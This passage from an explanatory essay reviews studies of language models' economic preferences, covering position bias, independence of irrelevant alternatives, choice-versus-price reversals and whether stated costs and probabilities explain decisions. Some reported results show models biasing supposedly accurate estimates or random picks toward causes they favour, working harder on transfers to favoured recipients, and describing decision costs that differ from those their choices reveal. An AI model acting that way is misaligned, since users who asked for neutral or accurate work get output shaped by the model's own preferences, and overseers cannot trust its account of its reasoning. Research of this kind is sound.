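To test whether the formula's extra flexibility improved its predictions, Chawla and colleagues fitted it to four fifths of the pairs and predicted the rest. In most cases, it did at least as well as a single ranking, with the largest gains on half-lives and the runaway car. In people's answers to the car question, it found one ranking that favoured children and pregnant women, which accounted for 59% of choices, and another that favoured doctors and executives, which accounted for 26%. Google's Gemma 4 31B had a single ranking, similar to the first.

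A model can produce several rankings without having several sets of values. On city populations, DeepSeek-R1 14B placed Denver third out of 50 in two of its rankings and 41st in its main one. Denver is the 19th largest American city, so the model's knowledge seems to be unstable.

Several rankings can't explain all the violations either. In 8 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the formula gave effectively one ranking, but the shortfall was still significantly larger than a single scale predicts. Something else must have caused it, such as noise that affects similar items together. The researchers acknowledge that they can't separate such noise from a mixture of rankings. Their seven models are also fairly small, with at most 35 billion parameters. The near absence of cycles in the largest models tested in *Utility Engineering* may therefore be real, even if a single scale with equal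 noise is too simple.

### Reading a preference from a model's raw scores

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, a July 2026 paper, the economists Joy Buchanan and Joshua Foster compare two-option and three-option menus directly. They tested twelve models, seven open and five proprietary, none of which reasoned in writing before answering. Each question described portfolios by their expected annual return and its standard deviation, a measure of how widely returns vary. For example, option A might have an expected return of 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and option B 12% with a standard deviation of 20%. The prompt ended with "I choose Option", and the model had to complete it with a single token, the unit of text that a model produces at each step.

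Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. At a sampling temperature of 1, it turns these scores into probabilities by the logit formula from the hotel experiment, with each token's raw score, *u*, in place of a room's value. Economists have to estimate people's values from many choices. But when an open model's answer is restricted to one token, an experimenter can read the difference *u*_A − *u*_B, which is the logarithm of the odds of A over B, from a single run. Buchanan and Foster did this for the open models. These scores aren't available for most proprietary models, so they estimated the odds by repeating questions, usually 20 to 50 times.

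The formula holds exactly for a model's tokens, but that doesn't show that a raw score is the utility of a portfolio. The model assigns the score to the letter A in a particular prompt, so the score can include a bias toward that letter or toward the first position in the list. The score could also change when another prompt lists the same portfolio with different alternatives, and the diagnostics test whether it does.

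To remove position bias, Buchanan and Foster asked each question again with the portfolios swapped and calculated

½[(*u*_A − *u*_B) − (*u*_A − *u*_B after the swap)].

Suppose one portfolio is worth 0.4 more than another, and being listed first adds 1 to a portfolio's score. The first-listed portfolio then leads by 1.4 when it is the better one and by 0.6 when it is the worse one. Half the difference between these leads is 0.4, which is the true gap in value, provided that the position bonus is the same in both layouts. But the model would usually choose whichever portfolio came first, 80% of the time when it was the better one and 65% when it was the worse one. The corrected figure therefore measures a preference that often would not determine the model's choice.

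### Six diagnostics

Buchanan and Foster calculated six scores between 0 and 1, using corrected odds where position could interfere:

- Completeness: the share of probability that the model gives to the permitted letters, as opposed to other tokens.
- Reflexivity: how equally the model treats two identical portfolios. A score of 1 means that it picks each half the time, and 0 means that it always picks the same position.
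- Monotonicity: how often the model favours a portfolio with a higher expected return and a lower standard deviation.
- Transitivity: how often the model favours A over C, given that it favours A over B and B over C.
- Continuity: if the model ranks B between A and C, whether it becomes indifferent to B at some point as C changes gradually into A.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): how little the odds between A and B change when the experimenter adds a third portfolio with a lower return and a higher risk than both.

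Every model scored 1.000 on monotonicity and continuity. The monotonicity result is reassuring, but it concerns a weaker kind of dominance than first-order stochastic dominance. A portfolio with a higher average return and a lower standard deviation can still offer a smaller chance of a very high return, so someone who likes risk could reasonably reject it. Completeness was at least 0.9 for every model except Llama 3.1 70B, which scored 0.758. The table gives the other three scores and β, the estimate of risk aversion explained in the next subsection.

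| Model | Reflexivity | Transitivity | IIA | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 0.001 | 0.983 | 0.322 | 0.003 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.014 | 0.957 | 0.644 | 0.003 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.000 | 0.968 | 0.122 | 0.004 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.088 | 0.994 | 0.824 | 0.011 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.797 | 0.986 | 0.327 | 0.008 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.836 | 0.994 | 0.920 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.269 | 1.000 | 0.763 | 0.005 |
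| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.072 | 0.857 | 0.498 | 0.004 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.503 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o | 0.009 | 1.000 | 0.301 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.008 | 1.000 | 0.586 | 0.004 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 0.000 | 0.987 | 0.802 | 0.004 |

GPT-4o shows the clearest contrast between menu sizes. Its choices between two portfolios never formed a cycle, but adding a third that no sensible investor would buy considerably changed its odds of choosing one of the original two over the other.

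### How averse to risk were the models?

Buchanan and Foster assumed that a model values a portfolio with expected return μ and standard deviation σ, both in percentage points, at

*V* = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

and that its raw scores rise by κ for each unit of *V*. A positive β means that the model dislikes risk. A larger κ means that it responds more decisively to a given difference in value.

All twelve models had a positive β, between 0.003 and 0.011. Differences of this size can affect the choice of portfolio. For example, a bold portfolio with a return of 10% and a standard deviation of 30% is better than a cautious one with 5% and 10% if β is below 5/875, or about 0.0057. By these estimates, GPT-4o, Gemma 2, Llama 3.1 8B and Ministral 3 would favour the cautious portfolio, and the other eight models would favour the bold one.

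The wording of the question can affect the estimate as much as the choice of model does. When the researchers listed the same figures more compactly, the estimate for Ministral 3 fell from 0.011 to 0.004, which would reverse its choice in this example. The estimate for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.009 to almost zero, while Gemma 4's stayed between 0.004 and 0.005 in all three wordings. The finding that models are averse to risk in this task is therefore more reliable than the ranking of the models.

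The formula is also only an approximation. It follows from a utility function in which the value of a return *x* is *x* − β*x*². This value starts to fall once *x* exceeds 1/(2β), which is a return of about 44% for Ministral 3 in the original wording. Taken literally, the function implies that Ministral 3 would prefer a return of 44% to one of 60%.

### How much does a third portfolio matter?

The IIA score is easier to interpret as a change in the odds of choosing A over B. If *D* is the change in the logarithm of those odds, the score is 2/(1 + exp(|*D*|)). Llama 3.1 8B's average score of 0.920 corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 1.2, and Gemma 4's 0.122 to a factor of about 15.

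Even a 15-fold change in the odds may not affect the decision. If a model favours A by 1,000 to 1 and the third portfolio cuts this to 65 to 1, the probability of choosing A over B falls only from 99.9% to 98.5%. But if the odds started even, the probability would fall from 50% to about 6%. Buchanan and Foster similarly conclude that the models' rankings are fairly stable but the strength of their preferences is not, and that this instability becomes visible only when two options are close.

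Being more decisive also lowers a model's IIA score. Multiplying all of a model's raw scores by ten would leave its rankings unchanged but multiply *D* by ten, which would lower the IIA score. Gemma 4 has the highest κ and the lowest IIA score, and Llama 3.1 8B has the lowest κ and the highest IIA score. The same pattern appeared when the researchers retrained Llama 3.1 8B to different values of κ. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite is an exception, with a high κ and an IIA score of 0.802, so decisiveness doesn't fully explain the differences between models.

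Buchanan and Foster suggest that sensitivity to position causes the sensitivity to a third option, on the grounds that the IIA and reflexivity scores vary together. Their table only weakly supports this explanation. Across the twelve models, the correlation between the two scores is only about 0.24, whereas the correlation between the IIA score and the logarithm of κ is about −0.64. Neither figure is precise with so few models, but comparisons of IIA scores between models should at least take κ into account.

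### When does position decide?

An appendix to Buchanan and Foster's paper shows that position bias also affects choices between portfolios that differ. In their main discussion, they describe the bias as harmless because, they say, it decides the choice only when the portfolios are identical. For the appendix, they counted how often the seven open models chose the same position after the portfolios had swapped places. This never happened in 1,260 comparisons where one portfolio had both a higher return and a lower risk. It happened in 14% of comparisons where the higher return came with higher risk, and in 42% where the two portfolios were about equally good by the models' own standards.

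An investor loses little from an arbitrary choice between two equally good portfolios. The 14% rate is more worrying because someone might want a model's advice on trade-offs between risk and return. The rate ranged from 4% for Gemma 4 to 20% for Qwen 3 8B. Gemma 4 had the lowest rate even though its choices between identical portfolios were as lopsided as possible, so a low reflexivity score doesn't predict how often position will override a real difference. That frequency depends on the size of the position bonus relative to the difference in value.

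Asking for an explanation before the choice made position bias worse in the four small models tested. For Llama 3.1 8B, the position bonus grew from 0.17 to 2.63 units of raw score. Choices also became more decisive, with κ rising from 0.04 to 0.18, but not enough to offset this, so the bonus rose from about 4 to 14 units of *V*. The bonus grew in the other three models too, and in Qwen 3 8B it switched from favouring the first position to favouring the second. Order had almost no effect on the reasoning models in the lottery experiments, so the benefit probably comes from training a model to reason, not merely from asking it to explain itself.

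### Film recommendations

Evidence from outside finance is similar. *Measuring the Inconsistency of Large Language Models in Preferential Ranking* (2024) found that adding or removing irrelevant options significantly changed how models ranked the rest. In *Do LLM Recommenders Obey Preference Axioms?*, Upadhyay tested four small open models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B, on recommendations built from a public collection of film ratings. The table shows how often they violated four conditions.

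| Condition | Share of tests violated |
|---|---|
| Transitivity | 5–13% |
| Sen's condition β | 4–6% |
| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | 30–59% |
| Sen's condition α | 37–65% |

The last two rows cover changes to the set of films, and Upadhyay concludes that models are much less logical about sets than about pairs. The economist Amartya Sen formulated conditions α and β for choices from sets. Condition α, or contraction consistency, requires the best option in a large set to remain the best in any smaller set that contains it. A model that recommends a certain thriller out of five films should still recommend it after someone removes one of the other four. Condition β requires that if two options tie for best in a small set, then in any larger set either both are among the best or neither is.

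The raw percentages exaggerate the difference, because some conditions are easier to satisfy than others. A model that picked at random would violate transitivity in 25% of triples. It would violate condition α half the time if the set shrank from three films to two, and three quarters of the time if it shrank from five to four. A model that always names a single best film satisfies condition β automatically. Even so, the violation rates for transitivity are well below the random rate, while a violation rate of 65% for condition α might not be.

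### Three conditions that are easy to confuse

Researchers use similar names for conditions that have different implications:

- Constant odds, which is what IIA means in the portfolio experiment: adding an option leaves the relative odds of the first two unchanged.
- Contraction consistency, Sen's condition α: removing options that the chooser didn't pick leaves its choice unchanged.
- The independence axiom of expected utility: mixing two lotteries with a third in the same proportion leaves the preference between them unchanged.

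Someone can satisfy contraction consistency and still violate the independence axiom. For example, a person might rank the four lotteries from Allais's questions as A, B, D, C and always pick the highest-ranked one available. Removing the lotteries they didn't choose would never change their choice, but preferring A to B and D to C violates the independence axiom. The portfolio experiment doesn't test that axiom, because it adds a third portfolio to the menu but never mixes it with the other two.

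Constant odds are a much stronger requirement than stable tastes. A viewer might be in the mood for a thriller on half of all evenings and for a comedy on the other half. Offered one of each, the viewer picks each 50% of the time. If someone adds a second thriller that is just as good, the viewer picks each thriller 25% of the time and the comedy 50% of the time. The odds of the first thriller against the comedy have fallen from 1:1 to 1:2, although the viewer's tastes haven't changed. This happens because a mood that raises the value of one thriller also raises the value of the other, so the noise in their values is correlated. The logit formula rules this out because it assumes independent noise.

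A shift in the odds is therefore weaker evidence of irrationality than a reversed choice. If a model always picks the thriller over the comedy when they are the only two films, but always picks the comedy when a third film is added, no fixed ranking can explain both choices. The switch might still be reasonable, for example if the third film revealed something about the user's tastes, but the experimenter would then have to describe the options differently, as in Broome's view of contexts.

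When choices vary from one run to the next, a change in the most common choice is only weak evidence of irrationality. If a viewer wants a thriller on 60% of evenings and a comedy on the other 40%, the thriller is the most common choice when there is one of each. If a second thriller is added and the viewer picks the two thrillers equally often, each gets 30% and the comedy becomes the most common choice. It would be stronger evidence if adding a film made the viewer more likely to pick one of the original films. That can't happen if the viewer draws a ranking at random each time from a fixed mixture, because any ranking that puts the comedy first out of three films also puts it first out of two.

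Correlated noise does not easily explain a shift caused by a clearly inferior option. If all of a model's rankings put the third portfolio last, the model never picks it and the odds between the other two stay the same. If the model sometimes picks it, the probability of picking either of the others can fall by at most the third portfolio's probability. The IIA score combines shifts that a mixture of rankings can produce with shifts that no mixture can. Comparing the probabilities of all three options before and after the third is added would separate the two kinds.

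### What do pairs leave out?

Two-option questions can detect cycles, violations of strong stochastic transitivity, and a preference for the first or second position. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning with Logic*, also use them to test negation invariance, which means that a model's answer should reverse when the question asks for the worse option instead of the better one.

Two-option questions can't detect a violation of contraction consistency that appears only in a larger set, however many are asked. A model might make transitive choices between pairs, choosing A over B, B over C and A over C, yet choose B when all three are available. Two-option questions also can't show whether a third option changes the relative odds of choosing the first two, or how position affects choices in a longer list. Swapping two options would not have uncovered GPT-3.5-Turbo's tendency to pick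 from the ends of a list of 11 bundles.

The number of menus that two-option tests leave out grows quickly with the number of options. Eight products on a shopping page form 28 pairs but 247 possible menus of two or more products, so testing every pair leaves out 219 menus. A single choice from one long menu can't reveal inconsistency, because it always fits some ranking. Testing consistency requires comparing choices from menus that share options. For three options, this takes twelve prompts, with each of the three pairs shown in both orders and the full set in all six. The experimenter would repeat each prompt many times in new sessions and check whether any option was chosen more often when another was added.

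## Do models choose, price and act on the same preferences?

Someone who prefers one lottery ticket to another should pick it when offered both, ask a higher price for it, and work harder to win it. Economists and psychologists call this requirement procedure invariance, meaning that how an experimenter measures a preference should not change which option ranks higher.

If a chooser's preferences are transitive and it prefers more money to less, it can't set a lower selling price on the ticket it picks than on the one it rejects. Its selling price for a ticket is the amount of money it considers exactly as good as keeping the ticket. Suppose it picks ticket P over ticket D, but would sell P for $3 and D for $5. It then considers P better than D, D as good as $5, $5 better than $3, and $3 as good as P, so P would have to be better than itself. No utility function can produce both the choice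 and the prices, even one that violates the independence axiom.

### Choosing the safer gamble, pricing the riskier one higher

People break this requirement in a predictable way. In 1971 the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people pairs of gambles, one with a high chance of a modest prize and the other with a low chance of a large prize. People often chose the first gamble but put a higher price on the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern in Las Vegas in 1973. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) reports that this pattern is typically much more common than choosing the second gamble but putting a higher price on the first.

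*Quantum Operation of Affective Artificial Intelligence* (2023) repeats an example from Amos Tversky and Richard Thaler, in which one gamble gives an 8/9 chance of $4 and the other a 1/9 chance of $40. The expected payoffs are about $3.56 and $4.44. Someone who cares only about expected payoff would choose the second gamble and sell the two for those amounts. Someone with square-root utility would choose the first and sell them for about $3.16 and $0.49. Both people's choices are consistent with their prices, but it would be inconsistent to choose the first gamble while asking $3.56 for it and $4.44 for the second. A language model could do this if it chose by the chance of winning but set prices by the expected payoff.

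A preregistered 2026 experiment tested Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek V4-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash Preview and GPT-5.5 for such reversals. It used 28 pairs of this kind and eight more in which one gamble dominated the other. For each pair, the model was asked which gamble it preferred and what it would sell each one for, with each question in a new session. Each question was asked ten times in each of three wordings, at both the model's lowest and highest reasoning settings, for a total of 25,920 calls.

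Let *c* be the share of choices that went to the safer gamble, and *v* the share of price comparisons in which the safer gamble had the higher price, with ties counted as half. If one pairs the choices and prices at random, they disagree at a rate of

*c*(1 − *v*) + (1 − *c*)*v*.

The first term covers the classic human reversal, and the second covers the opposite one. If a model chooses the safer gamble 80% of the time and prices it higher 35% of the time, the rate is 0.52 + 0.07 = 0.59, or 59%. The table gives the averages across the four models for the main wording.

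| | Lowest reasoning setting | Highest reasoning setting |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safer gamble, priced the riskier one higher | 38.9% | 25.4% |
| Chose the riskier gamble, priced the safer one higher | 9.5% | 5.3% |
| Total | 48.4% | 30.7% |

A model that answered at random would have a total of 50%, so we can learn little from the totals alone. But random answers would split evenly between the two kinds of reversal, and the models' answers did not. The difference between the first two rows equals the average of *c* − *v*. At the lowest setting, the models therefore chose the safer gamble about 29 percentage points more often than they priced it higher, and at the highest setting about 20 points more often.

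All four models had a lower total at their highest reasoning setting. Claude's fell the most and GPT-5.5's the least. The models were rarely inconsistent when one gamble dominated the other, so they could evidently compare gambles when a better chance of winning did not come with a smaller prize. Visible answers were about ten times longer on average at the highest setting, which might have helped, but Gemini improved without writing longer answers.

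So the models erred mainly in the same direction as people. But Lichtenstein and Slovic compared choices and prices from the same person, whereas this experiment compared answers from separate sessions. As in the common ratio test, uneven noise could explain part of the gap. A model that chose the safer gamble 90% of the time and priced it higher 70% of the time would add 20 points to *c* − *v*, even though it favoured that gamble in most answers to each question. Echenique and Tserenjigmid recommend comparing majorities in the common ratio test, and doing the same here would exclude such cases.

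The usual explanation for the human pattern is that people pay more attention to the prizes when asked for a price, because both are sums of money. According to *Preference reversal in quantum decision theory* (2015), people give payoffs more weight when they price gambles than when they choose between them. Reversals also occur without risk. In *Tradeoffs and Comparison Complexity* (2024), people tended to choose payments with shorter delays but to put higher values on those with longer delays.

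The simpler explanation, that models choose cautiously but price gambles by their expected payoffs, is easy to test. It can produce a reversal only if the riskier gamble has the higher expected payoff. In some of the 28 pairs, the safer gamble had the higher expected payoff, so separate results for those pairs would show whether the models' reversals also have another cause.

### Pricing one item and comparing two

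The prices a model gives can be inconsistent with each other even when it isn't asked to make a choice. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, described a user's tastes to six models and asked them two kinds of question about flights, apartments and hotel rooms. In the first, they asked for the most the user would pay for an item. In the second, they gave the models two items with their prices and asked how much the second price would have to change to make the user indifferent between them.

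Suppose a model answers that the user would pay up to $200 for a room that costs $150, and up to $260 for another that costs $180. The user would gain $50 from the first room and $80 from the second, so they would prefer the second until its price rose by $30. A consistent model should also answer $30 when asked directly how much the price could rise before the user stopped preferring that room.

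Ford and colleagues asked each question 15 times in separate sessions and compared the averages. Depending on the model, the two methods gave significantly different amounts in 42% to 88% of 48 comparisons. Models clearly favoured a different item under each method much less often, in one comparison each for GPT-5.5 and Qwen 3.6 27B and in six for Claude Opus 4.8. As with the portfolios in the previous section, the models' rankings were more stable than the strength of their preferences.

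These reversals may be rarer than those with gambles because Ford and colleagues counted only cases that sampling error could not easily explain, and because they did not design their pairs to set a likely prize against a large one. Their test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the user at every price, which may not hold for someone on a tight budget. The models were judging what somebody else would pay, so the results show how consistent their estimates are, not how consistent their own preferences are.

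### Do models write better for outcomes they prefer?

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models' preferences affect their effort. They first asked seven models to choose between two outcomes at a time, such as saving 1,000 people from a named country or saving 60 giant pandas. They then fitted a utility scale to each model's choices using the method from *Utility Engineering*. The scales predicted choices not used in the fitting with a mean accuracy of 0.944.

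They then asked the same models to write essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese into English. Each prompt described a competition and promised that if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. In one version, the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other, from the bottom third. Three other models judged the two entries without knowing about the promised outcomes. The researchers collected 8,400 pairs and ran three more comparisons to check that the models could do better or worse work on these tasks.

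| Entry | Compared with | Share of wins | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome | Less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Instruction to make the greatest effort | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
| "World-class" writer or translator | "Skilled" writer or translator | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome mentioned | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

Preferred outcomes made no significant difference for any of the 28 combinations of model and task. The result was the same when the gap in utility was larger and when the models could reason before writing an essay. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent choices between outcomes are not evidence that those outcomes motivate a model.

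One objection in the comments on *do llms have desires*, Ackerman's post about the experiment, is that the models could tell the competition was fake. Ackerman replied that harmful outcomes in the same prompts did change the quality of the work, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. Another objection is that the models were already doing their best, but the same models produced better work on the same tasks when given the effort instruction.

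A harder objection is that a model could care about pandas and still write equally well whichever cause the sponsor funds, because the user wants a good essay either way and developers train models to serve their users. The results for harmful outcomes don't settle this objection, since developers also train models not to help with such outcomes. The experiment shows that these preferences did not work as incentives for writing, but a preference could still affect behaviour where the model has more discretion.

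*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) found such effects. In one test, a user asked for the most accurate estimate of the number of spots on all living giraffes, and mentioned a bet that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause otherwise. Most models' estimates shifted towards the side that helped the good cause. In another test, users asked models to pick at random between two leisure activities. GPT models, Gemini models and some Claude models tended to pick the activities they had rated higher in a separate session. The paper also reports an exploratory experiment, the closest thing to a direct counterexample, in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient.

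The evidence so far suggests that a model's preferences affect its recommendations more reliably than its task performance. Zhou and Ackerman cite *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (Slama, Souly and colleagues, 2026) as finding that models' preferences matched their donation advice and refusal patterns but had mixed or no effects on task performance. The weight a model appears to give something can also depend on the setting. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave less weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in games than their answers to standard preference questions implied.

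### Do stated probabilities explain decisions?

When outcomes are uncertain, a decision depends on beliefs as well as preferences. A doctor who declines to diagnose heart disease may think it unlikely or may be especially worried about false alarms. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate beliefs from preferences. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked, in separate sessions, for the probability of a condition and for a decision to diagnose it, rule it out, or defer.

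If *p* is the probability of the condition, the three decisions have expected costs of

(1 − *p*) × (cost of a false positive), *p* × (cost of a false negative), and the cost of deferring.

If these costs are 1, 4 and 0.5, the model should rule out the condition when *p* is below 0.125, diagnose it when *p* is above 0.5, and defer in between. Yamin and colleagues estimated the costs that best explained each model's decisions, given the probabilities it had stated. They also asked the models what costs they were using. The table shows how often each set of costs implied the model's actual decision.

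| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with its own probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24.2% | 82.2% | 86.9% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58.0% | 74.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 54.8% | 61.3% | 85.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 73.1% | 94.5% |

One cost function therefore explains most decisions, but it differs from the one the models describe. All of them tended to exaggerate how much worse they considered a false negative than a false positive. The fitted costs had an advantage over the stated ones because the researchers chose them to match the decisions. A good fit can also reveal little about the models' preferences. In some settings the models deferred almost every time, which a near-zero cost of deferring is enough to explain.

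The last column shows decisions the models made after seeing the probability they had stated in another session. Seeing it made their decisions more consistent, but it also changed the fitted costs and made the models defer less. A doctor who already thinks the probability is 30% shouldn't become more willing to diagnose when reminded of it. So the decisions were fairly orderly under each prompt, but they revealed different preferences under the two prompts.

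In an earlier paper, *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026), Yamin, Tang and colleagues tested the stated probabilities without assuming how bad each kind of error would be. Suppose a model gives many patients a 30% chance of heart disease but diagnoses only some of them. If the patients it diagnoses turn out to be ill more often than the rest, its decisions must reflect information that the stated probability left out.

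This happened in all 16 combinations of four models and four medical problems. The researchers measured its size by predicting who was really ill, first from the stated probability alone and then from the probability and the decision together. Adding the decision reduced the squared error of the predictions by about 5% on average for DeepSeek-R1 and for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and by about 15% for Llama 4 Scout. Among the medical problems, heart disease had the largest average reduction, at about 16%. The models usually became more willing to diagnose an illness as their stated probability rose. The one clear exception was Llama on fever in children.

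A model can show this kind of gap without hiding or ignoring its beliefs. If its estimate varies between 25% and 35% and it happens to state 25%, its decision in another session will carry some information that the stated figure did not. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, account for this by treating each answer as a noisy sign of an underlying degree of belief. They gave models 16 prompts about each case, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets, then used some of the answers to infer the belief and predict the other answers. For the most capable models, the predictions put cases in the right order about 80% to 95% of the time. Weaker models were much less predictable.

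Other experiments give mixed results on whether models act on their own probability estimates. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) reports that models' decisions to accept or decline contracts were approximately rational given the chances of success they stated. In *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, however, irrelevant cues changed GPT models' investment advice even though the models' probability estimates stayed close to the correct values.

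### Are choosing and pricing different tasks?

A model's choices and prices could arguably differ without being inconsistent, because choosing and pricing are different tasks. In ordinary language, a selling price is often an opening bid, and a seller may leave more room to bargain over a ticket that could win $40 than over one that could win $4. In experiments, a payment rule can discourage people from inflating their prices. The seller names a minimum price, the experimenter draws an offer at random, and the ticket sells at that offer if it is at least the minimum. Overstating the minimum can then only lose the seller offers worth accepting. A model has no payment at stake, so it may name an opening bid, as an ordinary seller would.

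Research on humans gives this defence some support. Collins and James (2015) point out that an earlier experiment by Cox and Grether made reversals less common by having people price gambles in markets with other participants. This also changed the pricing task. A fall in reversals may therefore mean only that the two tasks have become more alike. The same could be true of the higher reasoning settings, if reasoning leads a model to calculate expected payoffs for both questions.

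Smolin and Wilder offer another version of the defence. They found that some less capable models' answers to differently framed decisions reflected the same belief on different numerical scales. For example, a model might call an event 60% likely and refuse a bet that is attractive at that probability, but still be more willing to bet on events it considers more likely. This could explain many of the discrepancies that Ford and colleagues found in the size of price differences, but not preference reversals, because stretching or shrinking a scale never changes which of two gambles has the higher price.

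Even if pricing and choosing are different tasks, a business that uses a model's prices to decide what to sell and its choices to decide what to keep will lose money when the two conflict. The difference would mean that the business should not treat the prices as a measure of what the model would choose.

An experimenter could avoid the dispute by replacing the pricing question with choices between each gamble and a fixed sum. For Tversky and Thaler's pair, the model would choose between the two gambles, between the $40 gamble and a certain $4, and between the $4 gamble and a certain $4. The last choice is easy, since a certain $4 dominates an 8/9 chance of $4. If the model usually picks the $4 gamble over the $40 gamble, but also picks the $40 gamble over a certain $4, its choices form a cycle that a difference between choosing and pricing can't explain. If it picks the certain $4 over the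 $40 gamble after pricing that gamble above $4, its choices are consistent and the error is in the price.

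## How can a real preference be told from a familiar answer?

GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 had almost perfect scores in the two-good budget tests, and a single utility scale predicted most of the choices that the largest models made in *Utility Engineering*. Records as orderly as these could have at least four explanations:

- Stable ordering: the model ranks the options by what they offer, and this ranking guides its choices.
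- Common phrase: a certain answer, such as "split it equally", often follows this kind of question in the training text, and the model repeats it.
- Textbook calculation: the model applies a formula such as expected value, whatever the options are.
- Role: the prompt describes a character, such as a cautious investor, and the model writes what that character would choose.

All four can produce consistent choices within one experiment, but they make different predictions about what happens when the experimenter changes it.

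| Explanation | New goods | New wording | New prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable ordering | Choices depend on what the goods are | Same choices | Choices fit the same utility function |
| Common phrase | Same answer if the question looks familiar | Answer changes when the cue words disappear | Same answer whatever the prices |
| Textbook calculation | Same formula for every pair of goods | Same choices, if the model can still do the arithmetic | Choices follow the formula |
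| Role | Choices suit the character | Choices change with the character | Choices fit while the role stays the same |

To tell a stable preference from a textbook calculation, an experimenter has to change the goods as well as the wording and prices. The two predict much the same choices when only the wording or prices change. GPT-3.5-Turbo used nearly the same rule to choose between meat and tomatoes as between its own income and a stranger's, which looks more like a calculation than a set of tastes.

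### Why passing GARP can't settle it

Afriat's theorem supplies a utility function for any record without cycles, including one that comes from a simple habit. Consider a chooser who always spends the same share of its budget on each good. Let the budget be *m* and the prices *p*₁ and *p*₂. If the chooser spends a share *s* on the first good, it buys *x*₁ = *sm*/*p*₁ and *x*₂ = (1 − *s*)*m*/*p*₂. Now suppose that it maximises *a* ln *x*₁ + (1 − *a*) ln *x*₂, which economists call a Cobb-Douglas utility function, with *a* between 0 and 1:

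1. Substituting the two quantities gives *a* ln *s* + (1 − *a*) ln(1 − *s*), plus terms that don't contain *s*.
2. Setting the derivative to zero gives *a*/*s* = (1 − *a*)/(1 − *s*).
3. Therefore *s* = *a*, whatever the prices and the budget.

A maximiser of this function would spend a fixed share of its budget on each good, so fixed-share spending satisfies GARP at all prices. With *a* = ½, the rule is to spend half the budget on each good, and its CCEI is 1. A model can follow that rule without using any information about the prices or the goods.

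Other simple rules also pass. The table shows how many of 100 points each rule puts on the first asset when the assets return $0.80 and $0.20 per point. The prompt can give these returns directly or as prices, where a dollar costs 1.25 points from the first asset and 5 from the second.

| Rule | Prompt states 0.8 and 0.2 | Prompt states 1.25 and 5 | Satisfies GARP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the points on each | 50 | 50 | In both wordings |
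| Points in proportion to the printed numbers | 80 | 20 | In both wordings |
| Everything on the larger printed number | 100 | 0 | Only when the prompt states returns |
| Everything on the higher return | 100 | 100 | In both wordings |
| Maximise √*x*₁ + √*x*₂ | 80 | 80 | In both wordings |

When the prompt states returns, a model that divides its points in proportion to the printed numbers makes the same choices as one that maximises a square-root utility function. When the prompt states prices, the choices differ, because only the utility maximiser converts the prices into returns. A model that puts everything on the larger printed number passes the test with returns but fails badly with prices, because it then always buys the more expensive dollars.

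The "half on each" habit and Cobb-Douglas tastes with equal weights lead to the same answer whatever the wording or prices. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to change the goods or ask for something other than a division of points.

### Do common phrases take over in unfamiliar formats?

Chen and colleagues conjecture that GPT-3.5-Turbo fell back on the midpoint when they stated prices in an unfamiliar way because phrases such as "50-50 split" and "equal split" are so frequent in texts about dividing things. They also conjecture that the frequency of "all or nothing" likewise led the model to choose the first or last bundle when they offered it a list of 11.

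The paper's own data count against the first explanation. An even split in every round would have produced a perfect CCEI, but GPT-3.5-Turbo scored well below that with the unfamiliar prices.

Occasional even splits are unlikely to explain the average CCEI of 0.70 in the social version. Suppose the model splits its points evenly when the returns are $1 and $0.10, for payoffs of $50 and $5, but follows its usual square-root rule when the returns are $0.80 and $0.16, for payoffs of about $66.67 and $2.67. Each pair of payoffs would have required only about 93 or 94 of the 100 points in the other round, so the two choices contradict each other. But their CCEI is still 0.94, and no such pair of choices could score much lower at the returns in the experiment.

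The published sample answers don't look like even splits either. At 1.25 and 5 points per dollar, the model put 40 points on money today under the new wording, down from 75 under the original. It kept all 100 for itself in the social version, up from 80, and spent 80 on meat, up from 70. These are single examples, but the new wording pushed them in different directions, which no one phrase would do.

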